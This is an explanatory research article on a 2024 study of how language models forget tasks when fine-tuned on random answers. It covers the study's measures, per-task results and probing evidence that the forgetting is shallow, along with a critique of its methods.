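# Leshem Choshen on unlearning: the 2024 study of when language models forget a task

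## What the study meant by forgetting and how it measured it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. Interest in it began with privacy law. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, date that interest to about 2016 and connect it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 17 gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but a model trained on that row contains no row to delete, only numerical parameters that every training example has shifted slightly. The sure way to remove the data is to train a new model without it, which usually costs too much for a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next).

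Copyright was another motive for unlearning, since language models can reproduce passages from their training text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, mention the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. They also mention a privacy fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned. When the motive is safety, the aim is to remove an ability, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, whichever documents the model learned it from. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They write that removing the influence of particular data often matters most for intellectual property, while removing a capability is the more practical aim for safety.

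### Facts, skills and the neglected question

In this literature, a fact is a single association, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A skill is the ability to answer an open-ended range of questions correctly, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The boundary is not sharp, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has forgotten the fact about Paris should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. The distinction still matters a good deal for testing, because someone who wants to remove a fact can write down many of the questions that would reveal it, but nobody can list all the questions that require a skill. The examples used to unlearn a skill are therefore only a sample, and the unlearning is of little use unless it extends to questions outside that sample.

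For this reason, experimenters treat facts and skills differently. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a study of facts, removed the skill-based questions from a set on hazardous knowledge so that what the model learned from one question would not carry over to the next. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) aimed for that kind of carry-over, so it used the training portions of a coding set and a school mathematics set as the material to forget, then tested the models on the separate test portions.

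Yoon and colleagues reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, with success measured against a model retrained without that set. They class attempts to lower a model's score in some domain as capability suppression, so they would not call any of this unlearning. Their objection has force because a skill usually can't be traced to a precisely specified set of data. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that removal applies to discrete pieces of data and cannot target patterns that a model has picked up across many of them. A drop in test scores alone cannot show whether the underlying information has been removed or the model has only been stopped from showing the skill or fact.

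In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) use "unlearning" in the broad sense. They study the generalization of forgetting, which is how far forgetting spreads from the examples used in training to new examples of the same task. They found that earlier work had paid comparatively little attention to this. Researchers had often checked for collateral damage by testing whether a model that had unlearned one thing still did well on unrelated tasks.

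The table of earlier studies that Liu and colleagues compiled partly supports this claim. Three of the studies used a subset of the training data to test whether unlearning had worked, and a fourth did not test it at all. Testing a model on particular records makes sense when the aim is to erase them, but it does not show whether the model has lost a skill. Other studies in the table went further, using rephrased or harder versions of the questions, though mostly about facts or particular texts.

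Eric Zhang, the first author, did the work at MIT with Leshem Choshen and Jacob Andreas. They released a preprint on 3 September 2024 and published the paper that year at COLM, a conference on language modelling. Zhang (2025) then submitted the work, with the same title and abstract, as a Master of Engineering thesis under Andreas, an associate professor at MIT according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Jacob Andreas* page. Choshen received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2022 and was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT from 2023, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Open-source language models* (2025), which announced that he would join the institute in September 2026. Before the forgetting study, he had studied the order in which neural networks learn their examples. With Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall, he reported in 2020 that different networks tend to learn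 the same examples early and the same ones late, and a 2022 paper tracked how language models learned grammar. That work prompted one of the experiments on forgetting, but the findings are the joint work of all three authors.

### The procedure

Zhang and colleagues first converted every task to two-choice questions, each with the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random from the alternatives. This makes the tasks comparable, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on all of them, but it also makes some easier than the originals.

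For each of the two answers, the researchers computed the likelihood that the model assigned to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged over the answer's length. They counted the answer with the higher average as the model's choice, so the model did not have to write anything. The prompt contained no worked examples.

The researchers report using 21 tasks, but their description and the table in their appendix both name 19. Four test commonsense and science knowledge (PIQA, CREAK and the easy and challenge versions of ARC), three test reading comprehension (BoolQ, SciQ and PubMedQA), one tests math (MathQA) and one concerns toxic language (ToxiGen). The other ten test language understanding. Several of these are entailment tasks, in which the model must judge whether one statement follows from another.

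Each task has a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set of held-out examples, which are not used in training. Each set has at most 1,000 examples. The researchers removed test questions that also appeared in the training set, and any item whose prompt and answer together exceeded 2,048 characters. For tasks without a validation set, they also used the test set to choose between versions of the model, which may make the accuracy before forgetting look slightly better than it was.

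The model in the main experiments was Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, in its base version, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. For each task it went through two rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples:

1. The researchers trained the model on the correct answers for up to 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) or until it got 99% of the training questions right. They kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.
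2. They trained that version on the same questions with random answers. In every epoch they picked afresh, for each question, either the right answer or the wrong one, with equal chances. This is random-label forgetting.

The opening round of fine-tuning on correct answers shows how well the model can do the task, and so how much it could lose. Without that round, a base model may do badly just because the format is unfamiliar, and poor performance after training on random answers would then prove little. The round also means that the experiment tries to undo what the model has just practised on the same questions, on top of whatever it had learned before.

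In both rounds the model learned only from the answers, not from the wording of the questions. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 3e-3 for the correct answers and 1e-4, thirty times smaller, for the random ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a large enough learning rate can always produce forgetting, so they picked one at which it happened gradually over several epochs. Their results are specific to that rate. At a higher one, the model might have forgotten tasks it retained in the study, perhaps along with much else it could do.

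The random-answer round ran for 100 epochs or until test accuracy fell below 50%, whichever came first. This rule is slightly odd because it uses test results to determine when training ends. A model hovering just above 50% has repeated chances to dip below it by luck, and the run then stops when forgetting looks complete. This bias can only exaggerate forgetting, so it may inflate the results on tasks where forgetting seemed to succeed, but it cannot explain why a model would still answer accurately after 100 epochs of training on random answers.

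### Two measures of forgetting

Forget accuracy is the share of held-out questions that the model gets right after the random-answer round. Zhang and colleagues derive two measures from it. The forget gap is the distance from guessing:

forget gap = forget accuracy − 1/2

A gap of 0 means that the model does no better than a coin toss. The name is easy to misread, since a large gap means little forgetting. The forget ratio compares the accuracy that the model lost with the advantage over guessing that it had to begin with:

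forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − forget accuracy) / (fine-tuned accuracy − 1/2)

A ratio of 1 means complete forgetting, and a ratio of 0 means no forgetting. If accuracy ends slightly below 50%, the ratio is slightly above 1.

An example from the paper shows why it uses both measures. Suppose a model scores 55% after forgetting. The gap is 0.05 whatever the model scored before, so the gap alone can't show how much skill the model lost. If its fine-tuned accuracy was 95%, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, and the training removed nearly all of the skill. If its fine-tuned accuracy was 56%, the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, because the model could barely do the task before and is hardly any worse at it now.

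The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is small. On a test set of 1,000 two-answer questions, chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error). The one-point loss in the 56% case is smaller than that, so the ratio of 0.17 could easily have been 0 or 0.4. In the 95% case, an error of the same size shifts the ratio by only a few hundredths.

### What random answers do to the model

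Zhang and colleagues describe random-label training as "simple, widely used, and often highly effective", citing the survey by Liu and colleagues. The survey is better evidence that relabelling in general is widely used than that random labelling is. Its table lists several methods that fine-tune a model on replacement answers, such as a refusal, but describes only one as random labelling, and that method also uses other techniques.

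Why should random answers make a model forget at all? A simplified calculation, which does not appear in the paper, makes the mechanism clear. Treat the model's response to a training question as a choice between two answers, and let z be the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is then σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 1/2 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Training lowers the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer it is shown. As that answer is right half the time and wrong half the time, the expected loss is

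L(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log(1 − σ(z))

and its gradient is

dL/dz = σ(z) − ½

The gradient is zero only at z = 0, where the two answers are equally probable. Training lowers z when the right answer is more probable and raises it when the wrong one is. The gradient's magnitude grows as z moves away from 0. It is only 0.05 at z = 0.2 but 0.45 at z = 3, where the right answer has a probability of about 95%.

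This works because the researchers redrew the answers in every epoch, leaving the model no fixed list to memorize. If they had drawn the answers only once, the model could have lowered its loss by memorizing them, and would have ended up confidently right on about half of the training questions and confidently wrong on the rest. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan et al. (2025) propose a more direct way to achieve a similar result, using an objective that maximizes the entropy (roughly, the evenness) of the model's predictions. With only two possible answers, entropy is also highest at z = 0.

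The two-answer version leaves out that training can also make both answers more likely at the expense of all other text. This is possible because the actual loss is computed over the tokens of each answer, and at every token the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary.

The accuracy measure is limited because it records only which answer the model considers most likely. If training on random answers lowered z on a held-out question from 3 to 0.1, the probability of the right answer would fall from about 95% to about 52%, but the model's answer would still count as correct. High forget accuracy therefore shows that the model still ranks the answers correctly, though its confidence may have fallen.

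The calculation also doesn't determine what happens on held-out questions. The loss covers only the training questions, at most 1,000 of them, and a model could become indifferent on those in different ways. It might lose the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones throughout the task, or it might change its response only to the training questions and answer the others as before. Either outcome would satisfy the training objective equally well.

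## Which tasks were forgotten and which were not

Zhang and colleagues report that after training on random answers, the models showed almost no preference between the two answers to the training questions, as intended. On held-out questions, they found three outcomes. For some tasks, accuracy hardly moved from where fine-tuning on correct answers had left it. For others, it fell but stayed above the pretrained model's level. For the rest, it fell below that level, in some cases to 50%.

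The researchers single out the second outcome because the model did not fully lose what it had just learned. They compare this to hysteresis, as when iron stays partly magnetized after the magnetic field is gone. However, some of the asymmetry probably comes from the much smaller learning rate in the random-answer round. A model that takes large steps in one direction and then small steps in conflicting directions will often not return to where it began.

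### Results by task

The table lists forget accuracy for all 19 tasks, ordered from least to most forgotten. The main runs used up to 1,000 training examples per task, and a second set of runs used 100.

| Task | What the model must do | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Judge whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ARC Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 0.86 | 0.84 |
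| MRPC | Judge whether two news sentences mean the same | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, across many genres | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CREAK | Judge whether a commonsense claim about a person or thing is true | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| ToxiGen | Judge whether a statement is toxic | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SciQ | Answer science exam questions | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| PIQA | Choose the workable way to do an everyday physical task | 0.69 | 0.71 |
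| WSC | Judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question from a medical abstract | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MathQA | Solve math word problems | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| CB | Judge whether a statement follows from a short text | 0.50 | 0.61 |
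| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| QNLI | Judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| RTE | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues report that models tend to forget entailment and grammar tasks and retain commonsense and science tasks. Many of the results fit this pattern. Accuracy ended at 0.50 on RTE, CB, QNLI and CoLA, and stayed well above that on ARC Easy, SciQ, CREAK and PIQA. But accuracy was still 0.79 on MultiNLI, an entailment task, and it fell to 0.50 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and on COPA, a commonsense test. Zhang and colleagues list COPA among the language-understanding tasks, but Wang, Pruksachatkun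 and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, the collection of tests that includes it, describe it as a test of causal reasoning.

The subject divide looks even weaker in the averages. Mean forget accuracy is 0.65 for the five entailment tasks (RTE, CB, QNLI, MultiNLI and WNLI) and 0.68 for the six commonsense and science tasks (PIQA, CREAK, SciQ, COPA and the two ARC sets). The two means are close mostly because of WNLI, without which the entailment mean drops to 0.57.

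The WNLI result seems likelier to come from a fault in the data or the scoring than from a lasting skill. Llama-2-7B scored 0.97 after a round of random answers, slightly above the human accuracy of about 96% that the SuperGLUE paper cites. It scored only 0.66 on WSC, which uses the same kind of pronoun puzzle in another format. WNLI also has a problem in its development set, the questions used to check a model during its construction. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn in *GLUE*, the earlier collection that introduced the task, that some of these questions share a sentence with a training question but have the opposite answer, so a model that memorizes the training set gets them wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the 0.97 score.

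Even without WNLI, subject poorly predicts how much an individual task is forgotten. Both ARC sets consist of school science questions, but they ended 36 points apart.

The WSC score raises a different problem, because a model without the skill would not always score 50%. On SuperGLUE's test questions, always giving the more common answer scores 65.1% on WSC and 62.3% on BoolQ. In MRPC, the more common answer is correct for 68% of the sentence pairs. If the questions that Zhang and colleagues used had a similar balance, a model that always gave the more common answer on WSC would score about 0.65, and the apparent forget gap of 0.16 would not show that any skill remained. MRPC's 0.80 is too high to explain this way.

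### Forgetting one task by training on another

Zhang and colleagues also measured cross-task forgetting, the loss of accuracy on one task after random-label training on another. The amount of forgetting depended much more on the task they tested than on the task they trained on. Models stayed fairly accurate on commonsense tasks whichever task they were trained on, while their accuracy on language-understanding tasks was generally easy to disrupt. After training on random answers to science questions, for example, the models still answered other science questions accurately but began to answer entailment questions at random. The models forgot many tasks more thoroughly after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task.

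Training on random answers to science questions did not damage science more than entailment, which suggests that random-label forgetting does not delete the skill it targets. The results point to a more general change, perhaps a weaker preference between the two answers in the prompt, which some tasks withstand better than others. If so, choosing the training questions gives the experimenter little control over which skill the model loses.

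The forget ratio takes fine-tuned accuracy as its starting point, so how strongly the results support this reading depends on whether, in the cross-task runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the task they were about to test. They do not say. Suppose they had fine-tuned it only on the task whose answers they later randomized. Then, even if the random answers had done no damage, a tested task with a pretrained score of 55% and a fine-tuned score of 90% would show a forget ratio of 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. A task with a pretrained score of 78% and a fine-tuned score of 82% would show a ratio of only 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13.

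Both surprising results could arise this way. The tested task would matter most because the ratio mostly reflected how much that task gains from fine-tuning. A task's own random answers would often look less effective than another task's because only the model trained on the task itself would have gained anything from fine-tuning. The researchers may well have avoided this problem, and their statement that models "begin to produce random labels" on entailment suggests a real change. Reporting each model's accuracy on the tested task just before the random-answer round would show whether they did.

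They also found that training on random answers to commonsense questions generally made models forget other tasks the most. This may be partly because runs ended early once test accuracy fell below 50%. If that rule followed accuracy on the task used for training, a run on an easily forgotten task would end early, while a run on a resistant task such as PIQA would last the full 100 epochs, or about 33,000 updates with 1,000 examples in batches of three. Commonsense tasks might therefore cause more forgetting of other tasks simply because the model trained on them for longer.

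### Fewer examples, flipped answers and other models

The failures may be due to too few training questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 examples per task instead of 1,000 and concluded that forgetting was similar. The means were close, at about 0.69 with 100 examples and 0.65 with 1,000, but some tasks differed widely. BoolQ ended at 0.77 with 100 examples and 0.50 with 1,000, and QNLI at 0.71 and 0.50. No task fell to 0.50 with 100 examples, while eight did with 1,000. Those eight averaged 0.63 with 100 examples, while the average for the other eleven hardly changed (0.74 against 0.75).

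More examples therefore went with more forgetting mainly on the tasks where forgetting succeeded. ARC Easy stayed near 0.85 regardless of the number of examples, which supports the researchers' narrower claim that this number is not the main reason some tasks resisted forgetting. But the claim holds only for the range they tested. MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples, and these runs don't show what 100,000 random answers would do.

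The comparison also changes the length of training along with the number of examples. An epoch of 100 examples contains a tenth as many updates as an epoch of 1,000, so with the same limit of 100 epochs, the smaller runs could make only about 3,300 updates. BoolQ may have resisted forgetting in the smaller run because training was shorter, rather than because there were fewer distinct questions. A run with 100 examples and ten times as many epochs would separate the two explanations. For some tasks, the difference in size is also less than tenfold, because CB has only 250 training examples in total, COPA 400, WSC 554 and WNLI 634.

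Flipped labels were the second check. Here the researchers trained the model on the wrong answer every time. They assumed that a model could at worst become wrong wherever it had been right, so that its lowest possible accuracy was 1 minus its fine-tuned accuracy, and they changed the forget ratio to match:

flipped forget ratio = (fine-tuned accuracy − forget accuracy) / (2 × fine-tuned accuracy − 1)

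This denominator is twice the original one, so the same loss of accuracy gives half the ratio. A model that falls from 90% to 50% has a ratio of 1 under the original measure and 0.5 under this one. Only the ordering of the tasks is comparable between the two sets of runs, and the researchers found the same trends in both. The tasks that models did not readily forget when trained on random answers were also hard to make them forget with consistently wrong ones. The researchers concluded that this probably comes from how fine-tuning interacts with the task, rather than from the use of random answers.

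The researchers also repeated the random-label runs on two older models that, like Llama-2-7B, are base models: GPT-J-6B, which is slightly weaker, and GPT-2, which is about 98% smaller at 124 million parameters. Both had lower fine-tuned accuracy, but the pattern of forget ratios was broadly the same, so the results are unlikely to be peculiar to Llama-2-7B. The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence, because the forget ratio is unstable for any task that a model barely learned.

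### How far the accuracy figures can be trusted

The stopping rule affected the final scores. Eight tasks ended at 0.50 to two decimal places, and none ended between 0.51 and 0.55. Eight models that were guessing would normally scatter on both sides of 50%, by a point or two on a test of 1,000 questions and by more on smaller tests. We would expect such a tight cluster if each run stopped as soon as its accuracy fell below 50%. The 0.50 is therefore the accuracy at the moment the run stopped, and the model might have recovered in the next epoch.

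Suppose a hypothetical model's accuracy averages 54% and fluctuates from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of it falling below 50% is about 2.3% at any one check, but about 90% at least once over 100 independent checks. Successive epochs are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the rule could still easily make a task look completely forgotten when the model retains a little skill at it.

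When a task has more of one answer than another, accuracy can dip without any further loss of skill. If 62% of the answers on BoolQ were "yes", a model that no longer used the passage and drifted from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would fall from 62% to 38%, and the run would stop during the fall. Training for a fixed number of epochs and averaging accuracy over the last several would avoid both problems.

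Accuracy can also understate forgetting, because it doesn't measure lost confidence. In a separate experiment on the order of forgetting, Zhang and colleagues counted an example as forgotten once the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 60%. By that standard, a model whose confidence fell from 95% to 57% on every held-out question would have forgotten the whole task, but its forget accuracy would not have dropped.

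Single-answer tests ignore the probabilities behind a model's choice, and other work on unlearning has found that they can also mislead in the opposite direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that seemed to have forgotten Harry Potter when tested on their single most likely response, but still produced correct answers when many responses were sampled. The gap between the two tests varied by unlearning method, and for some methods the tests agreed.

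The flipped-label runs partly address this objection. Training on random answers can at most make the model indifferent between the options, whereas training on consistently wrong answers teaches it to prefer the wrong ones. If that preference carried over fully to held-out questions, accuracy would fall well below 50%. On the resistant tasks, the flipped-label runs followed the same pattern as the random-label runs, so the held-out answers cannot simply have changed along with the training answers.

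A partial loss of confidence is still possible, because accuracy would not detect it with flipped labels either. The paper does not state whether the flipped runs kept the 50% stopping rule, which would have ended them before a full reversal could appear. Comparing the average probability of the right answer on held-out questions before and after forgetting would measure confidence more directly.

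The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so the reader cannot tell how much a task's score would change with a new draw of random answers. The large gaps between tasks are far beyond sampling error on 1,000 test questions, but some tests were probably much smaller. SuperGLUE withholds the answers to its test questions, and its development sets contain only 57 questions for CB and 100 for COPA. If the researchers used those sets, the standard error at an accuracy near 50% is about 6.6 points for CB and 5 for COPA. MultiNLI most needs a repeat, because its forget accuracy was higher with 1,000 random answers (0.79) than with 100 (0.61), and a single run cannot show whether that difference is a real effect or chance.

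## Why some tasks resisted, and whether the skill was still there

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a task's forget ratio could be predicted from its difficulty, the model's confidence in the right answers, or the task's breadth. Breadth here means how much the model's internal states vary across the task's questions.

### Difficulty, confidence and breadth

The researchers found no consistent relation between a task's difficulty and its forget ratio. They measured difficulty by accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers. The two ARC sets even contradict the idea that harder tasks are harder to forget, since the model retained the easy questions and forgot the harder ones.

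One complication is that fine-tuned accuracy is also part of the forget ratio, which can be rewritten as

forget ratio = 1 − (forget accuracy − 1/2) / (fine-tuned accuracy − 1/2)

If two tasks end at 60% accuracy, the one that started at 95% has a ratio of 0.78 and the one that started at 70% has a ratio of 0.50. Easy tasks therefore get a higher ratio for the same final accuracy, which could hide a tendency for models to retain them.

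Confidence might explain why some tasks resisted forgetting, since a model that strongly prefers its answers may need a larger parameter update to change them. Before the random-answer round, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, which can differ widely between tasks with the same accuracy. Lower confidence was only weakly associated with more forgetting.

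The paper is inconsistent about whether confidence predicts forgetting. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that it "(weakly)" does, in the results that it is partially predictive, and in the conclusion that it is not predictive. Zhang kept "weakly" in the thesis abstract of May 2025.

The argument about larger updates also has a gap. Training brought the models close to indifference on the training questions of every task, so strong preferences did not prevent forgetting there. The tasks differed on held-out questions. If training lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 2 on every held-out question, a model that started at log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%) would end at 1 (73%) and still choose the right answer, while a model that started at 1 would end at −1 and choose the wrong one. Confidence would then predict forget accuracy even though training had pushed both models equally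 far.

To measure breadth, the researchers used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. Similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so the questions of a narrow task should lie close together and those of a broad task should be spread out. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each question and computed the total variance:

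total variance = (1/n) Σ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for question i, h̄ is the average over all n questions, and the double bars denote distance. The result is the average squared distance from the center. It equals the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the individual numbers in the hidden state. (The text gives the layer as the second to last, but the caption of the plot gives it as the fifth to last.)

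The model tended to forget more when the total variance was smaller, so broader tasks were harder to forget. The relation is again loose, but the measure is convenient because it requires only the questions, not the answers.

Total variance may partly reflect the format of the answers. By the end of a question, the model is already computing its answer, and in 13 of the 19 tasks the answer is one of a few fixed labels, such as "yes" and "no". In the other six (the two ARC sets, SciQ, PIQA, COPA and MathQA), each question has its own answers. But format alone does not explain which tasks resisted, because mean forget accuracy is about 0.65 in both groups.

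These are all correlations over about twenty tasks. With 19 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and one of that size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Testing three predictors also raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%, if the three are independent. The tasks overlap too, since several test entailment and two use the same kind of pronoun puzzle. An experiment could test confidence more directly by stopping the first round of fine-tuning at different points on a single task, then comparing how well the resulting models forget it.

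None of the three measures predicted which individual examples a model would forget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other, unidentified effects dominate among examples of the same task. This is a particular problem for the confidence explanation, because if strong preferences resist change, the model should also retain its most confident answers within a task. The breadth explanation applies less directly to single examples, since breadth is a property of a whole task.

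### The order of learning and forgetting

The researchers found one weak regularity among individual examples. Prompted by Choshen's earlier work on learning order, they asked whether the order in which a model forgets examples is related to the order in which it learns them. A pretrained model can already do part of most tasks, which makes it hard to say when it first learns an example. They therefore recorded the order of forgetting during the random-answer round, then retrained the same model on the correct answers and recorded the order of relearning. For relearning, they lowered the learning rate to 3e-5, a hundredth of the original, so that the model would not learn everything in one epoch.

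The researchers counted an example as forgotten in the first epoch when the model's confidence in the right answer was 0.6 or lower, and as learned in the first epoch when it was 0.6 or higher. Preliminary experiments suggested that the exact threshold mattered little. The researchers excluded examples that the model never forgot or never relearned, and did not plot tasks with 100 or fewer remaining examples.

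Across the remaining tasks, the examples a model learned first tended to be the last it forgot. The relation was modest but consistent. Zhang and colleagues suspect it is not stronger because fine-tuning mostly adapts the model to a task's format and teaches it little new, so the order may depend more on the model's initial state than on the examples.

The study's design may produce some of this relation, because relearning started from wherever forgetting had stopped. An example that slipped below the threshold in the final epochs might still have had a confidence of 58%, and would need only a little training to count as learned again. An example forgotten much earlier might have fallen to 45% by then. The last examples forgotten would then be the first relearned, whatever their content. The analysis also leaves out the examples that were never forgotten, which are the most resistant and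 most need explaining.

### Reading the answers from the hidden states

Random-label forgetting could work by suppression, which stops a model from showing a skill, or by removal, which takes the underlying information out of the model. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to see what information they hold. In this case it received the hidden state h for a question paired with one of its answers, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct:

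p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b, while the language model stays fixed. The researchers trained probes on the training set and tested them on the test set, using hidden states from the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model after random-label forgetting. They used the fifth-to-last layer, after finding that accuracy was similar at most layers except the very early and very late ones. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, more than there were training questions, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. To limit this, the researchers penalized large weights and stopped training early.

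Probe accuracy hardly changed after forgetting, even on tasks where the model had begun to answer at random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting is "shallow". They reason that if a probe can still separate right answers from wrong ones, the information must still be in the hidden states, and training must have changed how the model turns it into an answer.

A model can behave this way. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's hidden states can still contain a piece of information when its outputs reveal nothing about it. The last layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and only the differences between scores affect the output. If moving the hidden state in some direction raises all the scores equally, the output stays the same, so it doesn't reveal anything the model encodes along that direction.

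They also found cases of this in Llama-2-7B, using other unlearning methods. After unlearning a set of news articles, three versions of the model gave wrong years for a party described in one of the articles. The researchers had trained a decoder on an earlier layer's hidden states, using other questions about the articles, and it produced the right year for all three versions.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for why suppression comes first. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their output but could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer. A consistent push from the training data caused the early change.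 Random variation between batches caused the later one by gradually moving the parameters away from their old values.

Suppression took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the loss of internal representations took time proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore makes suppression take three times as long and the later loss nine times as long. Similarly, a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later.

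These results fit the probe finding, and Zhang and colleagues did use a small learning rate for forgetting. But Luo and colleagues never trained on random answers, which add their own noise and might speed up the later loss. Probing the model at intervals during a much longer run on random answers would show whether the skill eventually disappears from the hidden states too.

### Doubts about the probe

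Inferring shallow forgetting from a probe's success is open to doubt because the probe is itself a trained model, and it may have learned the task rather than read the property from the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by comparing probe accuracy on a real task, labelling words by part of speech, with accuracy on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorizing labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

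A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the gap between them, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The results favor linear probes like the ones in the forgetting study, though even these can memorize a good deal. Penalizing large weights could also improve selectivity, but early stopping made little difference on this task.

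Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, which casts doubt on the assumption that this accuracy depends only on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

Zhang and colleagues report no control task. Memorization is less of a worry than in Hewitt and Liang's test, where words recur, because Zhang and colleagues removed test questions that also appeared in the training set. But with up to 1,000 labelled questions, the probe might still learn to judge entailment itself, using general features of the text such as whether the two sentences share words. Almost any language model represents such features, so the probe's accuracy could stay high even if forgetting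 had destroyed something more specific to the task. Training the same probe on a model with random weights, or on simple counts of shared words, would show how much of its accuracy comes from these features.

The researchers also write that fine-tuning largely did not affect probe accuracy. If this includes the first round, on correct answers, the probe did not detect what the model gained from that round and could hardly detect the loss of that gain. The result would then show that the information from pretraining survived, but would be weak evidence about what fine-tuning had added.

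Even when a probe finds real information in a model, the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information from the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, and checking whether it could still predict words. A linear probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When that information was removed, BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at about 94%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%.

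Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) reached a similar conclusion with entailment models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. In a related experiment on the full dataset, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the models started with random representations instead.

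The same may be true of the forgotten skills. A hidden state could contain enough information to identify the right answer even if the model never used that information to choose. Elazar's method could test this by removing the information the probe detects from the hidden states of the fine-tuned model, before any forgetting. If the model's accuracy then falls to chance, it was using that information, and finding the information intact after forgetting would be much stronger evidence that the skill was suppressed.

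A low probe score would not have shown that the skill was gone, either. Rupa and Andy (2026) describe an unlearning method in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that pushed probe accuracy below chance while the two classes remained separable. If a probe is right 20% of the time on a balanced two-way choice, reversing its answers makes it right 80% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a text-generating decoder to recover information from a model that had appeared to forget it when tested with linear probes.

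### Random labels in image models

Researchers who study the deletion of training data have a better baseline, because they can retrain a small model without the data and compare it with the unlearned model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, included a retrained model when they probed image classifiers after unlearning. Several methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but a linear probe could still recover that class well.

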